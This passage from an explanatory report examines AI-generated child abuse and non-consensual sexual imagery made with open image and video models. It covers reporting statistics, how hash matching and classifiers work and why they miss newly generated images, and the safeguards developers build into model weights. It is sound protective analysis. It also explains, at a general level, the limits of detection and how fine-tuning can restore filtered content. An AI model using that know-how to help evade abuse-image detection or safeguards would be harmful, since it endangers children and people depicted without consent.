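Offenders also make and share their own fine-tunes. In 2023 the IWF found just over 100 posts on one forum by users who claimed to offer models for making abuse images, and the most popular threads had tens of thousands of views. In December 2025 it found 202 models on one forum. Some reproduced the likenesses of identified abuse victims, and others reproduced those of child actors or young athletes. Britain has since made it an offence to create or share such models.

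These counts do not show whether the number of models doubled. The IWF does not say whether it examined the same forum each time, and a post may offer several models or none that work. The IWF had no authority to test the models in 2023. Still, the forums show that sexual demand led to new variants. The evidence of intent is clearer for AI CSAM than for Civitai, because people went beyond using the best model available and made models for a purpose that no legitimate developer would serve.

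The claim that most offenders prefer open models is less certain. The IWF's evidence comes largely from forums whose members care a great deal about anonymity. People who use a phone app or a chatbot to make a sexual picture of a classmate have little reason to discuss it on the dark web. In 2025 the IWF also found chatbot sites that offered illegal images, and members of the public had reached them through advertisements on mainstream social media. Customers of these sites do not need to know what kind of model produces the pictures.

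### What reports to NCMEC count

Most of NCMEC's reports come from companies describing what they found on their own services, so it learns a lot about hosted tools but very little about people who run models at home. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports of all kinds in 2025, and the 1.5 million linked to generative AI cover very different events.

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Reports (all minimums) |
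| --- | --- |
| Suspected abuse images that Amazon found in training data | 1,100,000 |
| Abuse images that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users who put an abuse file into an AI tool without a written prompt | 145,000 |
| Users who uploaded a file and wrote a prompt to try to generate AI CSAM | 30,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI CSAM | 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as sexual conversations | 3,000 |
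| Unclear use of AI | 133,000 |

About three quarters of the reports therefore came from companies scanning training data, and this scanning accounts for most of the apparent surge in AI CSAM. The Stanford audit recommended this kind of safeguard, which could have kept known abuse images out of LAION-5B.

The confusion began with the reporting form, which has a single box labelled "Generative AI". Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, had learned from interviews that companies ticked the box for many different reasons. In her open letter to the clearinghouse, *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, she described how journalists and politicians had spent six months treating Amazon's reports as evidence of a flood of AI-generated images.

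Many of those reports may not have involved abuse images. An Amazon spokesperson said the company deliberately set its scanner to flag too much, which produced "a high percentage of false positives", according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports included neither the files nor their hashes, so NCMEC's staff could not check them.

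Earlier years may have the same problem. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If it ticked the same box on all of them, they would make up nearly half of that year's 67,000 AI-linked reports.

Pfefferkorn concluded that there had never been a massive increase in AI CSAM. NCMEC's full breakdown, published two months later, complicates this because even without the training-data scans, about 318,000 reports remain for 2025, nearly five times the total for 2024. But the largest identifiable group of these reports involves people who put existing abuse images into AI tools, and another large group is too vague to classify. The clearest cases are the 7,000 reports of users who generated or possessed AI CSAM, and NCMEC has not published a comparable number for 2024 that would show how fast they are growing.

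NCMEC's staff also label individual files, and they marked more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. The companies that submitted files marked only about 11,000. The staff count is a better measure of AI images than the number of reports, because someone looked at each file. It is about ten times the IWF's total for 2024 and 2025, although it covers an extra year and the two organisations apply different laws and definitions.

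In 2024 and 2025, NCMEC learned of more than 275 children who had been directly victimised with AI CSAM, in many cases by someone in their lives. Such an offender needs only an ordinary photograph of the child and a tool that will alter it, which could be an open model or a hosted service.

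## Why hash matching misses newly generated images

Many online platforms look for abuse images by hash matching, which compares each upload with a list of images that analysts have already confirmed. This works well on pictures that people keep sharing, but it misses newly generated ones, such as an abuse image made from an ordinary photograph of a child, because no analyst has seen them and they are not on any list.

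Unlike Stable Diffusion's safety checker, hash matching runs on a platform's own servers, where users cannot switch it off. It also inconveniences very few people. Someone looking for lawful pornography loses nothing when a platform blocks confirmed abuse images, whereas filtering the training data made Stable Diffusion 2.0 worse at generating ordinary pictures of people. Demand for lawful sexual images therefore creates little pressure to remove hash matching.

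### From a confirmed image to a blocked upload

IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* explains that an assessor first looks at each image, decides whether it is criminal, and records its severity and the apparent age and sex of the children. Software then computes the image's hash, and the IWF adds it to a list it shares with subscribing companies. Their software computes the same kind of hash for each upload and checks it against the list. If it finds a match, the company can block the upload and report it.

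Davis and Rosen (2019) point out in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* that a company can match hashes without having the original picture. This matters because possessing the picture would usually be a crime.

The IWF's list includes both exact hashes, which change completely if a single pixel changes, and perceptual hashes, which depend on what the picture looks like.

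*Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a paper by the British communications regulator Ofcom, gives a simple example of a perceptual hash. A program converts a picture to greyscale, shrinks it and divides it into 25 squares. It writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one, and the 25 digits are the hash. Another copy of the picture has light and dark areas in the same places, so its digits will be the same or nearly the same.

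The best-known perceptual hash for abuse images is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft (2009) donated to NCMEC. Microsoft's researchers had created it, and Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, had developed it further. PhotoDNA is free, but users have to sign a licence, and most of them are organisations that deal directly with child abuse material. Meta, then called Facebook, released its own perceptual hash, PDQ, as open-source code in 2019, so even a small model hub can use it without asking permission.

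### Who keeps the lists

Two of the main hash lists, kept by NCMEC and the IWF, cover child sexual abuse material. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Its analysts review each image at least three times before adding its hash. The IWF's list had 3,224,085 hashes, including 317,101 added during 2025, and the IWF's *All-time hash data* reports that 54 of its members subscribed.

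Companies choose whether to use NCMEC's hash list. Just over 300 companies reported suspected child exploitation to NCMEC in 2025, and most of them were not using its list, though some may have used another.

StopNCII keeps a list of hashes of non-consensual intimate images of adults. The people depicted create the hashes on their own phones or computers, so the pictures never leave their devices. NCMEC runs a similar service, Take It Down, for sexual images taken before someone turned 18. The service, which shares its name with the US law, received more than 130,000 requests in 2025, covering over 273,000 images and videos.

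Victims can use these services without sending a nude picture to strangers, but they have to know about the picture and have a copy of it. A woman who hears that a colleague has made fake nudes of her cannot submit them unless she has the files. The UK's planned list of intimate images would also cover only pictures that somebody has already found.

### Why a new picture does not match

PDQ turns a picture into a hash of 256 bits. pkg.go.dev's *PDQ* (2026), the documentation for one version of the program, lists the steps. The program shrinks the picture, converts it to grey and reduces it to a grid of 64 by 64 points. It then describes the grid as a combination of waves of light and dark, and keeps 256 numbers for the coarser waves. Each number above the median becomes a 1, and the rest become 0s.

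To compare two hashes, a program counts the positions where their bits differ, a number called the Hamming distance. The short hashes 10110010 and 10010011 differ in the third and eighth positions, so their distance is 2. For PDQ, Meta recommends treating two pictures as a match if the distance is 31 or less.

Copies of the same picture usually have hashes that differ by far less than that limit. In *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) tested PDQ on 225,887 abuse images from ten Australian police investigations. When they saved the images in other file formats, about 95 percent of the hashes did not change, and 99.96 percent stayed within 30 bits of the original.

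Unrelated pictures are much further apart. Each of the 256 bits has about an even chance of differing, so the average distance is 256 × ½ = 128. If the bits are independent, the standard deviation is √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8. In *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2023) compared each of a million Flickr photographs with 50 others chosen at random and found an average distance of 128 bits and a standard deviation of 8.2. For an unrelated picture to count as a match, its distance would have to be 97 bits below the average, or about 12 standard deviations.

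If the bits were independent coin tosses, this would almost never happen, but it occasionally happens with real photographs. The closest pair in McKeown and Buchanan's comparisons was only 10 bits apart, perhaps because the two photographs showed almost the same scene. Even rare exceptions matter when a platform compares every upload with millions of hashes, which is a good reason to have a person check a match before anyone acts on it.

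PDQ treats a newly generated abuse image like any unrelated picture, because its hash records the pattern of light and dark, not who is in the picture. Ofcom notes that hashing cannot connect very different pictures of the same person or object. The hash of a new image of a known victim may therefore be as far from the hashes of her listed photographs as the hash of a mountain picture would be. PDQ avoids false alarms for holiday photographs because their hashes are far from those on the list, and it misses the new image for the same reason.

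Loosening the threshold would not solve this. A threshold of 100 bits is 3.5 standard deviations below the average distance between unrelated hashes, so about one unrelated pair in 4,000 would count as a match. Against a list of three million hashes, a holiday photograph and the new abuse image would each match about 750 entries by chance, so the platform could not tell them apart.

### Amazon's million false alarms

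Amazon used a loose threshold when it screened training data for its AI models. In 2025 it scanned billions of items from the public web and removed 1,098,047 that might have been abuse images. It reported all of them to NCMEC.

Amazon has since had people review the items. They confirmed 4,376 as abuse images. The other 99.6 percent were false alarms, and Amazon withdrew its reports of them.

The loose threshold was reasonable for cleaning training data, because losing a million harmless pictures out of billions does a model very little harm, while a missed abuse image could end up in the training set. It was a bad choice for reporting, because NCMEC had to handle more than a million reports that produced almost no useful leads. A platform that blocks users' uploads or closes their accounts also needs a stricter threshold than a developer who is only discarding pictures.

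### What matching can still do

Hash matching remains useful because people often share the same pictures. Only 48 percent of the 29.4 million images and 28 percent of the videos that companies sent to NCMEC in 2025 were unique. Images of one abused child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in reports over 20 years. Automatic matching spares analysts from looking at many of these images again, leaving them more time for new ones, which may show a child who is still in danger.

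According to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, analysts add realistic AI images to the same hash list as photographs, so platforms can block further copies once an analyst has found the first. In 2025 these images made up about 1 percent of the abuse images the IWF recorded.

Hash matching helps less when people keep making new AI images instead of sharing the same ones. One hash can stop 1,000 people from sharing the same picture, but if each of them generates a different one, analysts have to find and hash 1,000 pictures, many of which may never circulate again. Open models make it easy to keep generating new images, and offenders who want images made to their own taste have less reason to collect old ones.

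Developers can also use the lists to remove known abuse images, such as those in LAION-5B, from training data. This would miss AI-generated abuse images that nobody has reported yet, and such images may become more common on the web.

### Hashes of model files

A single model can produce any number of new images, so listing the models themselves may be more efficient. An exact hash works for any kind of file, including a LoRA. A hub that has removed a deepfake model can keep the file's hash and refuse later uploads of the same file. Police can also use hashes to search a seized computer for known models.

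An exact hash identifies only an identical copy. A later version of a LoRA has different weights and therefore a different hash. So does a LoRA trained independently on photographs of the same person, even if users could not tell the two models' pictures apart.

PDQ cannot fill this gap because it compares pictures, and a model file is not a picture. A comparable test for models would have to examine what they produce, and very few organisations could lawfully run such a test on models that make child abuse images. The IWF notes that a LoRA file sometimes contains the captions or filenames of its training images, so investigators can learn what the file is for without running it.

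### Classifiers for unseen images

Finding new abuse images requires a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples what such images tend to look like and then scores each picture for how likely it is to be one. In the LAION-5B audit, Thorn's classifier scored images that were missing from the hash lists. Classifiers usually make more mistakes than strict hash matching.

As an illustration, suppose that people upload 1,000,000 pictures to a platform and 100 of them are illegal. A classifier detects 90 percent of the illegal pictures and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the lawful ones.

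| | Illegal | Lawful | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 90 | about 1,000 | about 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 998,900 | about 998,910 |
| All uploads | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier labels 99.9 percent of the pictures correctly, but only 8 percent of those it flags are illegal. Lawful pictures outnumber illegal ones by almost 10,000 to 1, so even a tiny error rate means it flags more lawful pictures than illegal ones.

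For this reason, a developer's published accuracy can mislead. If the developer tested the same classifier on 1,000 illegal pictures and 1,000 lawful ones, the classifier would flag 900 of the first group and one of the second. The developer could correctly report that 99.9 percent of the flags were right. A platform needs to know how often the classifier wrongly flags lawful pictures its own users upload, and how many illegal pictures the platform is likely to encounter.

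Someone also has to look at the flagged pictures. IWF analysts averaged 28 seconds per image in their 2023 forum study. At that rate, checking 1,090 pictures would take about eight and a half hours. A platform with a billion uploads would need about 8,500 hours, most of it spent on innocent pictures. Classifiers are much more efficient where illegal pictures are common, such as on the computer of someone who collects them.

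False alarms are also unlikely to affect all users equally. A classifier is more likely to flag a family photograph of a toddler in the bath, or lawful pornography with a young-looking adult, than a landscape. Even trained people find some pictures hard to judge. In 2025 the IWF assessed more than 600,000 images and videos from a British police database and judged a significant proportion not to be criminal, in some cases because assessors could not be sure the material showed a child.

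Classifiers can wrongly flag lawful adult images, a problem that hash lists mostly avoid. A hub with a lot of lawful pornography would probably get more false alarms than a site for landscape photographs, and its users would have more reason to complain.

Classifiers help even less with non-consensual images of adults because, like Stable Diffusion's safety checker, they cannot detect consent. Platforms that allow lawful nudity depend heavily on reports and hashes from the people depicted.

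### Telling generated images from photographs

When someone finds a new abuse image, investigators need to know whether it shows a real child who is in danger. Analysts at the IWF used to recognise many AI images by their polished look. By 2025 they could no longer rely on this, because some AI images were grainy and badly lit, like the photographs of real children they see every day.

If the police mistake a photograph for an AI image, they may not search for a child who needs rescuing. The opposite mistake may lead them to spend time looking for a child who does not exist, or investigating an event that never happened. A better classifier for abuse images would not solve this problem, since it would flag both photographs and AI images.

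The IWF began hashing abuse images in 2015, so a picture that matches an entry from before 2022 almost certainly did not come from a modern image model. A new image has no earlier entry to match, so hash matching cannot show whether a model generated it.

Uncertainty about new images may also help offenders in court. The IWF warns that they could claim genuine photographs of abuse are AI-generated, particularly in countries that treat the two differently. It says such arguments are still limited in child abuse cases, but courts are already hearing disputes about whether other kinds of evidence are real.

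### The privacy objection

Hash matching and classifiers both scan everyone's pictures to find a small number of offenders. Many people object to this, especially when the pictures are in private messages or personal storage.

Critics also worry about who controls the hash lists. Very few people may lawfully look at the original images, so users cannot check that every hash belongs to an abuse image. A government could, for example, push to add political material. Ofcom accepts that it may be impossible to verify that nobody has added hashes by mistake or for improper reasons. It also reports that researchers have produced approximate versions of pictures from their perceptual hashes, so a leaked list could harm victims.

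Supporters of scanning reply that hash matching reveals almost nothing about ordinary users. The program compares strings of digits, and nobody needs to look at a picture unless it matches. With a strict threshold, an innocent picture will rarely match. Analysts at NCMEC and the IWF also check the entries repeatedly, which gives some protection against mistakes, though this would be less reassuring if a government took control of the lists.

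The reply is much weaker for classifiers. In the example above, reviewers would have to look at about 1,000 lawful pictures to find 90 illegal ones, and some of the lawful pictures would be private photographs of people's own children. A platform may reasonably accept this for public posts but not for private messages.

End-to-end encrypted messages are even harder to check, because the platform cannot see the pictures in them. Software would have to check each picture on the sender's device before it is encrypted. The IWF argues that services can do this while preserving privacy. Critics fear that once such software is on everyone's phone, governments will demand that it search for other things. Apple planned to check photographs on customers' devices with its own perceptual hash, NeuralHash, but dropped the plan in 2022 after widespread criticism.

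Hash matching finds only known images, so it would miss new ones even if every messaging service used it. Finding new images would take a classifier, and the privacy objection is strongest against classifiers. Platforms also cannot detect images that someone generates on a home computer and never uploads. Any technical safeguard against that would have to be in the model itself.

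## 2023 to 2026: safeguards built into open models, and the arrival of open video

Developers who publish a model's weights have to put safeguards in place before release, because they can't change the copies on other people's computers. They can filter the training data, remove a concept after training, train the weights to resist later fine-tuning, or limit who gets the file and on what terms. Researchers have made progress on the first three since 2022, but most developers of popular open video models have published little or nothing about using them.

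### Filtering the training data

A model trained without sexual images can't draw them well until someone trains it to. The best evidence that this deters people comes from Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose filter caused the protests of 2022. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai with three sexual search terms and got at least 179,345 image hits for versions 1.x but only 128 for versions 2.x. They also counted 37,075 NSFW models built on 1.x, 199 times the 186 built on 2.x.

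Most of that difference has little to do with sexual images. Version 1.x had 0.49 NSFW models for each non-NSFW model, and 2.x had 0.20. These ratios imply about 75,700 non-NSFW models for 1.x and 930 for 2.x, so 1.x also had about 81 times as many non-NSFW models. The remaining factor of about two and a half is specific to sexual content.

People with no interest in nudity therefore avoided 2.x too, presumably because of its new text encoder, its poor pictures of people and the add-ons already available for 1.x. But the filter may still explain part of the 81-fold difference. Many hobbyists make both sexual and non-sexual models, and if they stayed with 1.x for the nudity, they also used it for their other work. One Reddit user wrote that 2.0 was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content", while another complained about celebrities and artists in the same sentence.

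Experiments with language models isolate the effect of filtering better. Casper and colleagues describe a project that removed text about biological threats from the training data. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model, and the resulting models withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Filtering seems to work best on whole technical fields and much less well on simple tendencies, such as toxic language. Nudity may be closer to toxic language, since there is less to learn about it than about virology, so these results could overstate how well filtering works in image models.

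For child safety, a developer could instead remove children from the training data and keep the adult sexual images. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, using a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in. They found that current detectors can't find every child in a dataset, and that filtering gave limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight ones. It also made the models worse at innocent pictures related to children. These findings suggest that Unstable Diffusion's plan to exclude all children from its datasets would not protect any model whose weights it published.

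Whichever images a developer filters out, a user with a copy of the weights can train the missing content back in.

### Removing a concept after training

*A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) notes that unsafe concepts often survive data filtering. Concept removal, or "unlearning", is meant to suppress them in the finished model.

A common method trains a copy of the model to respond to a sexual prompt as the original would to a similar, non-sexual one. It minimises ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε₀(x_t, t, c′)‖², where ε₀ and ε_θ are the noise estimates of the original and the copy, c is a prompt containing the unwanted concept, and c′ is a similar prompt without it. A second term usually penalises changes in how the copy responds to unrelated prompts. Without this term, a model that had unlearned nudity might also get worse at generating swimmers or portraits.

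Other methods edit the layers that connect the prompt to the picture. *Empty SPACE* (2026) reports editing these layers in SDXL with about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, slightly less than the model needs to generate a picture. Any developer who can run the model therefore has enough memory to edit it this way.

Methods for removing concepts from image models have improved. *GRACE* (2026) reports strong reductions in every category of unsafe image it tested, with little change to unrelated subjects. However, *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) found that after standard removal methods were applied, nearly 1,000 of 4,000 images still showed the removed concept, even though the prompts were not designed to bring it back.

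Some of this research also needs to be redone for newer models. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) found that several methods depend so heavily on the design of older diffusion models that they are difficult or impossible to transfer to flow-matching models such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5.

### Training weights to resist fine-tuning

A model that has unlearned nudity may relearn it quickly, because the training that suppressed it may have changed very little inside the network. Researchers have therefore tried to make relearning slow, an approach they call immunisation.

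The developer's program simulates a hostile user by fine-tuning a temporary copy of the model on the unwanted content. It measures how well the copy has learned that content, then adjusts the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would be less effective. If A(θ) stands for the weights after simulated fine-tuning, the developer wants weights θ that make the error on unwanted images, L_bad(A(θ)), as large as possible while keeping the error on ordinary images, L_good(θ), small. These goals conflict because the model uses many of the same weights to draw clothed and unclothed people.

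In *GIFT* (2025), Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues tried to preserve the model's ordinary abilities during this process. In tests on objects, art styles and NSFW content, their method resisted LoRA and DreamBooth fine-tuning better than two earlier methods. According to Kamachee and colleagues, the protected models withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on NSFW images and could still learn from harmless ones. The ability to learn from harmless images is very important for adoption, because a base model that nobody could fine-tune would have no LoRAs and probably few users.

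Casper and colleagues caution that outside testers usually find much less resistance than developers of tamper-resistant training methods report, and that even thousands of training steps may cost an attacker very little. They found no mention of such methods in the technical reports of 16 prominent open models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, calls these approaches promising but "early-stage and technically demanding".

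### Gates, licences and gradual release

A developer can also put conditions on downloading a model. Black Forest Labs released the image model FLUX.2 [dev] in November 2025. Its download page, *FLUX.2-dev*, requires users to share their contact details, agree to a non-commercial licence and acknowledge an acceptable use policy. This gives the company a record of who downloaded the model and grounds for complaint against a business that misuses it.

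Gradual release gives a developer time to learn how people misuse a model before the weights are public. Kamachee and colleagues suggest offering the model first as a hosted service, then letting customers fine-tune it on the company's servers, and then releasing some layers while keeping the rest. The last stage would be slow for image models because, as Casper and colleagues point out, the user's computer and the company's server would have to exchange data at every step of making a picture.

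No experiment has tested gates or licences in a way comparable to those on filtering and unlearning. DALL-E 2's record suggests that keeping a model on the company's servers deters misuse, but it offers little evidence about gates, the forms that people fill in before downloading a model. Once anyone has shared a copy elsewhere, later users can download it without filling in the form.

### Stable Diffusion 3 and the woman on the grass

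Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in June 2024. Users quickly found that it made grotesque pictures of people with tangled or misplaced limbs, most famously of women lying on grass. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024) reported that some users blamed "censorship", meaning the removal of adult images from the training data.

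The theory is plausible because Stability AI had admitted that the filter for Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed too many ordinary pictures of people, a similarity that Techzine noted. An overly strict detector might also misclassify pictures of people lying down as pornography, so a filter could have removed many harmless examples of that pose.

But Techzine described the explanation as speculation, and the model differed from its predecessors in other ways that could have affected anatomy. Medium was also one of the smaller models in a planned family, with 2 billion parameters compared with 8 billion for the largest. Nobody outside the company could tell from the flawed images alone how much each of these factors contributed.

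The company said Medium had beaten SDXL on detail, variety and following prompts in internal tests, according to The Decoder's *Stability AI apologizes for disappointing Stable Diffusion 3*. If so, the tests evidently included too few people in unusual poses, which was a failure of testing regardless of what caused the bad anatomy.

Many businesses were more worried about the licence. 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* reports that companies feared new fees that would not fit how they made money, and that some joined hobbyists in planning their own models with more permissive terms. According to The Decoder, Stability AI then clarified that the model was free for non-commercial use and for companies with annual revenue below $1 million. The launch therefore gave people who did not want pornography at least two reasons to look for other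 models.

In October 2024, Stability AI announced Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a picture of a woman lying on grass. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass* (2024) quotes the company's admission that Stable Diffusion 3 Medium "didn't fully meet our standards or our communities' expectations". If Stability AI filtered the training data for 3.5 as strictly as for 3 Medium, the filter can't have been the main cause of 3 Medium's problems.

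Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 3 both led users to expect that removing sexual images from the training data would ruin anatomy, although the evidence that filtering caused the problem is much weaker for Stable Diffusion 3. A developer who releases a filtered model now has to show that it draws bodies well, or people will blame the filter for errors such as extra arms.

### What FLUX reports

Black Forest Labs has described its safeguards in more detail than most developers of open image models. Black Forest Labs (2026) says it filters several categories of nude and pornographic material out of its training data and works with the IWF to remove known child abuse images. It gives the same reason Mostaque gave in 2022, that a model can combine lawful features into an unlawful picture. After training, the company fine-tunes its models several times to suppress certain concepts, both when they make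 pictures from text and when they alter existing photographs. Safeguards on altering photographs matter particularly for fake nudes, which usually start from a photograph of a clothed person.

This combines data filtering with concept removal, which makes sense because each may catch what the other misses. How well it works is harder to judge, because Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) says only that the company takes steps to filter "harmful and illegal content". The company's August summary for FLUX 3, which follows an EU template, reports more than a billion training images, including "safety-filtered" datasets. The European Open Source AI Index found no training code, scientific paper or list of data sources for FLUX.2 [dev].

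*From Celebrities to Anyone* found that earlier Flux models are a common base for fine-tunes that make fake nudes. If the newer safeguards work, FLUX.2 should account for a smaller share of these fine-tunes than of other fine-tunes. A low share of both would mean only that people had not adopted it.

### Ten open video families

Open video models became good enough to produce realistic results in 2025, and Ding and colleagues see developers and hobbyists repeating what happened with Stable Diffusion and Flux. The IWF linked these models to the sharp rise in AI-generated abuse videos that year. In December 2025, Kamachee and colleagues published the most detailed study of which open video models people use for sexual content, and they have since revised it.

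In October 2025 the researchers searched Hugging Face for general-purpose video models from 2024 or later with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month, and grouped these into ten families. They then checked over 50 websites, apps and chat groups to see where they could count how often each family appeared in sexual and other content. Most had no usable counts, so they settled on six Reddit forums with more than 100,000 members each, three of them sexual, along with Civitai and an archive of its models.

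The table gives each family's share of the sexual hits and of the other hits in percent, rounded, with the six smallest families combined.

| Model family | Reddit, other forums | Reddit, sexual forums | Model variants, other | Model variants, sexual | Civitai videos, other | Civitai videos, sexual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wan 2.x | 16 | 40 | 41 | 62 | 91 | 94 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24 | 46 | 9 | 8 | not counted | not counted |
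| HunyuanVideo | 9 | 6 | 24 | 16 | 3 | 5 |
| LTX-Video | 11 | 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Six others | 41 | 8 | 24 | 9 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |

Kamachee and colleagues conclude that people use the four named families disproportionately for sexual content. This is convincing only for Wan and perhaps Stable Video Diffusion. HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video each have a larger share of sexual content than of other content in just one of the three comparisons, and for both, the average ratio of the two shares is below 1.

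### What the search hits measure

Each Reddit search hit is a post that mentions a model, so the number of hits doesn't show how many videos people made with it. Some posts only ask for help, complain about bad results or announce a new version, and someone can make hundreds of videos without posting any. Older models have also had more time to accumulate posts. Stable Video Diffusion dates from 2023, so its 46 percent may partly reflect what people were using before Wan existed.

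People probably also talk about models differently in the two groups of forums. One of the three general forums is r/StableDiffusion, where enthusiasts discuss almost every new model. If members of the sexual forums mostly post finished work, they will mention the few models that work best. This could explain why the six smallest families got 41 percent of the hits in the general forums but only 8 percent in the sexual ones, even if both groups used the same models.

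The study searched for the model names "Cosmos" and "mochi", which are also ordinary words, and a forum for AI art surely has pictures of galaxies and Japanese sweets that could match. This makes little difference to the main result. Leaving out both model families would lower Wan's Reddit ratio from 2.54 to about 2.3.

Reddit searches can also miss misuse outside Reddit. For comparison, the study counted hits for Grok Imagine, a hosted video generator whose owner, xAI, deliberately allows some sexual content. Grok Imagine had 0.58 hits in the sexual forums for every hit in the others, compared with 1.39 for Wan. A few weeks after the count, people used Grok's image editor to make sexual images of women without their consent on an enormous scale.

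Civitai's counts of finished videos are closer to actual use, but they omit videos that people keep private and cover only one website's users. None of the three measures shows whether a video depicts a real person. Kamachee and colleagues saw no sign that the ten families were used mainly for cartoons, so general sexual use is a somewhat better proxy for fake nudes with these families than with Pony or Illustrious.

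### Sexual content or quality

On Civitai, Wan led by almost as much among non-sexual videos as among sexual ones. Compared with HunyuanVideo alone, Wan had 19 times as many sexual videos and 28 times as many non-sexual ones, so its lead over that model was smaller for sexual content. On Reddit, Wan's lead over HunyuanVideo was larger in the sexual forums, where it had nearly 7 times as many hits, than in the general ones, where it had less than twice as many.

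The Civitai figures deserve more weight because they are counts of videos rather than mentions, and they suggest that Wan was popular because of its quality. But Civitai's other users may have preferred Wan partly because hobbyists had already made so many add-ons for it, including sexual ones. Wan accounted for 62 percent of sexual model variants and 41 percent of other variants, so people who wanted sexual videos put disproportionate work into adapting it.

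Alibaba, Wan's developer, says it filtered all the training data using NSFW scores. The company gave no details and did not reply when Kamachee and colleagues asked for them. The filter may have been too weak to matter, or it may have worked until hobbyists retrained the model on sexual content. Either way, Wan still became the most popular open model for sexual videos. Stable Diffusion 2.0's training data was filtered too, but that model was unpopular for ordinary pictures as well as sexual ones. The comparison suggests that a filter alone may not keep people away from a model that is clearly better than its open rivals.

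### Whether the harm is foreseeable

Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers will "foreseeably contribute to mitigatable downstream harm" if they train a realistic video model without effective filtering, add no adequate safeguards after training and publish the weights. "Foreseeably" seems justified, because by 2025 any developer could see what people had done with Stable Diffusion and could expect some of them to do the same with video.

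Whether the harm was "mitigatable" is harder to establish, because that depends on how much of it a safeguard would have prevented. The researchers couldn't measure this directly, since so few developers explain what they did. The documents for four of the ten model families mention filtering training data for safety, each in less than a paragraph. Only those for Nvidia's Cosmos describe safeguards added after training, and only those for CogVideoX mention testing for sexual content. None describes a gradual release or a test of the model after hostile fine-tuning. Five licences mention non-consensual images. The researchers wrote to all ten developers, but only the developer of CogVideoX replied, saying briefly that it had filtered some NSFW data and tested the model.

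A developer whose documents mention no safeguards may still have used some, and some of the companies are based outside English-speaking countries and may have published details in other languages. The documents also do not predict how people use the models. Stable Video Diffusion's licence has one of the longer passages on non-consensual images, yet the model had the most hits in the sexual forums.

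Academic research on defences against deepfakes has also tended to overlook non-consensual sexual images. *AI/ML Deepfake Research is Misaligned with AI-Generated Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery* (Qiwei, Santo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 highly cited papers on such defences. Thirty-four never mentioned these images, five mentioned them in passing, and none designed a defence against them. However, the review searched for work on detection and watermarking, so it would have missed most research on unlearning. Detection does little to help someone depicted in a fake nude, because they are harmed even if every viewer knows it is fake.

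In *Deepfake Liability*, Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky argue that a model without basic safety measures has a design defect, like a car without brakes, and that its maker should be liable for sexual deepfakes made with it. Such a claim would be easier to make against a company that skipped a cheap safeguard than against one whose safeguard somebody else removed.

### Whether friction helps

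Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards on new models are worthwhile even though Wan is already available to everyone, because small obstacles still discourage many people. They cite research finding that removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent, although determined users could still find the pirated copies. They also note that many people who make fake nudes are teenagers with little technical skill.

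The analogy is imperfect because removing a link from a search engine inconveniences each person who looks for it, while filtering a base model inconveniences the hobbyist who fine-tunes it. Once that hobbyist uploads the result, many teenagers can use it through an app without noticing that the base model was filtered. Restrictions at hubs, app stores and search engines should therefore affect casual users more directly than safeguards in the weights.

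Safeguards in the weights can still help if they make fine-tuning so laborious that few hobbyists bother, or if the resulting sexual variants are noticeably worse. They also matter more the further a new model improves on those already available. If the next open video model is much better than Wan but hard to adapt for sexual content, people who want fake nudes will have to accept less convincing results from older models.

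Early decisions can also have lasting effects. People still use models trained on the original LAION-5B. Once a community has built tools and add-ons around an unprotected model, its members have less reason to switch to a later one with safeguards.

### The case for open release

Neither Kamachee and colleagues nor Casper and colleagues want developers to stop publishing weights. Open models let outside researchers examine how a system works, spread its benefits beyond a few rich companies, and let people adapt it to needs that those companies ignore. Much of the research on concept removal has used open models such as Stable Diffusion. Casper and colleagues also say it is unclear how much risk open models add compared with hosted ones. Grok's developer, for example, kept control of its model but still let people abuse it.

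Some safeguards would also be harder for small developers to adopt. A large company can afford to run a hosted service for months before releasing weights, but a university group usually can't. Data filtering and concept removal are more practical for developers of all sizes, particularly since some removal methods need only an ordinary graphics card.

Adults who want lawful sexual images have an interest in open models too. Kamachee and colleagues accept that such images can have consensual and ethical uses, and that some countries may protect them as free expression. They acknowledge that a model needs nearly the same abilities to make a sexual image of a consenting adult as to make a fake nude of someone who never agreed. A developer who removes one ability therefore largely removes the other, which gives people who want lawful images a legitimate reason to train nudity back in. The fine-tunes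 they share will also work for people who want fake nudes of a classmate.

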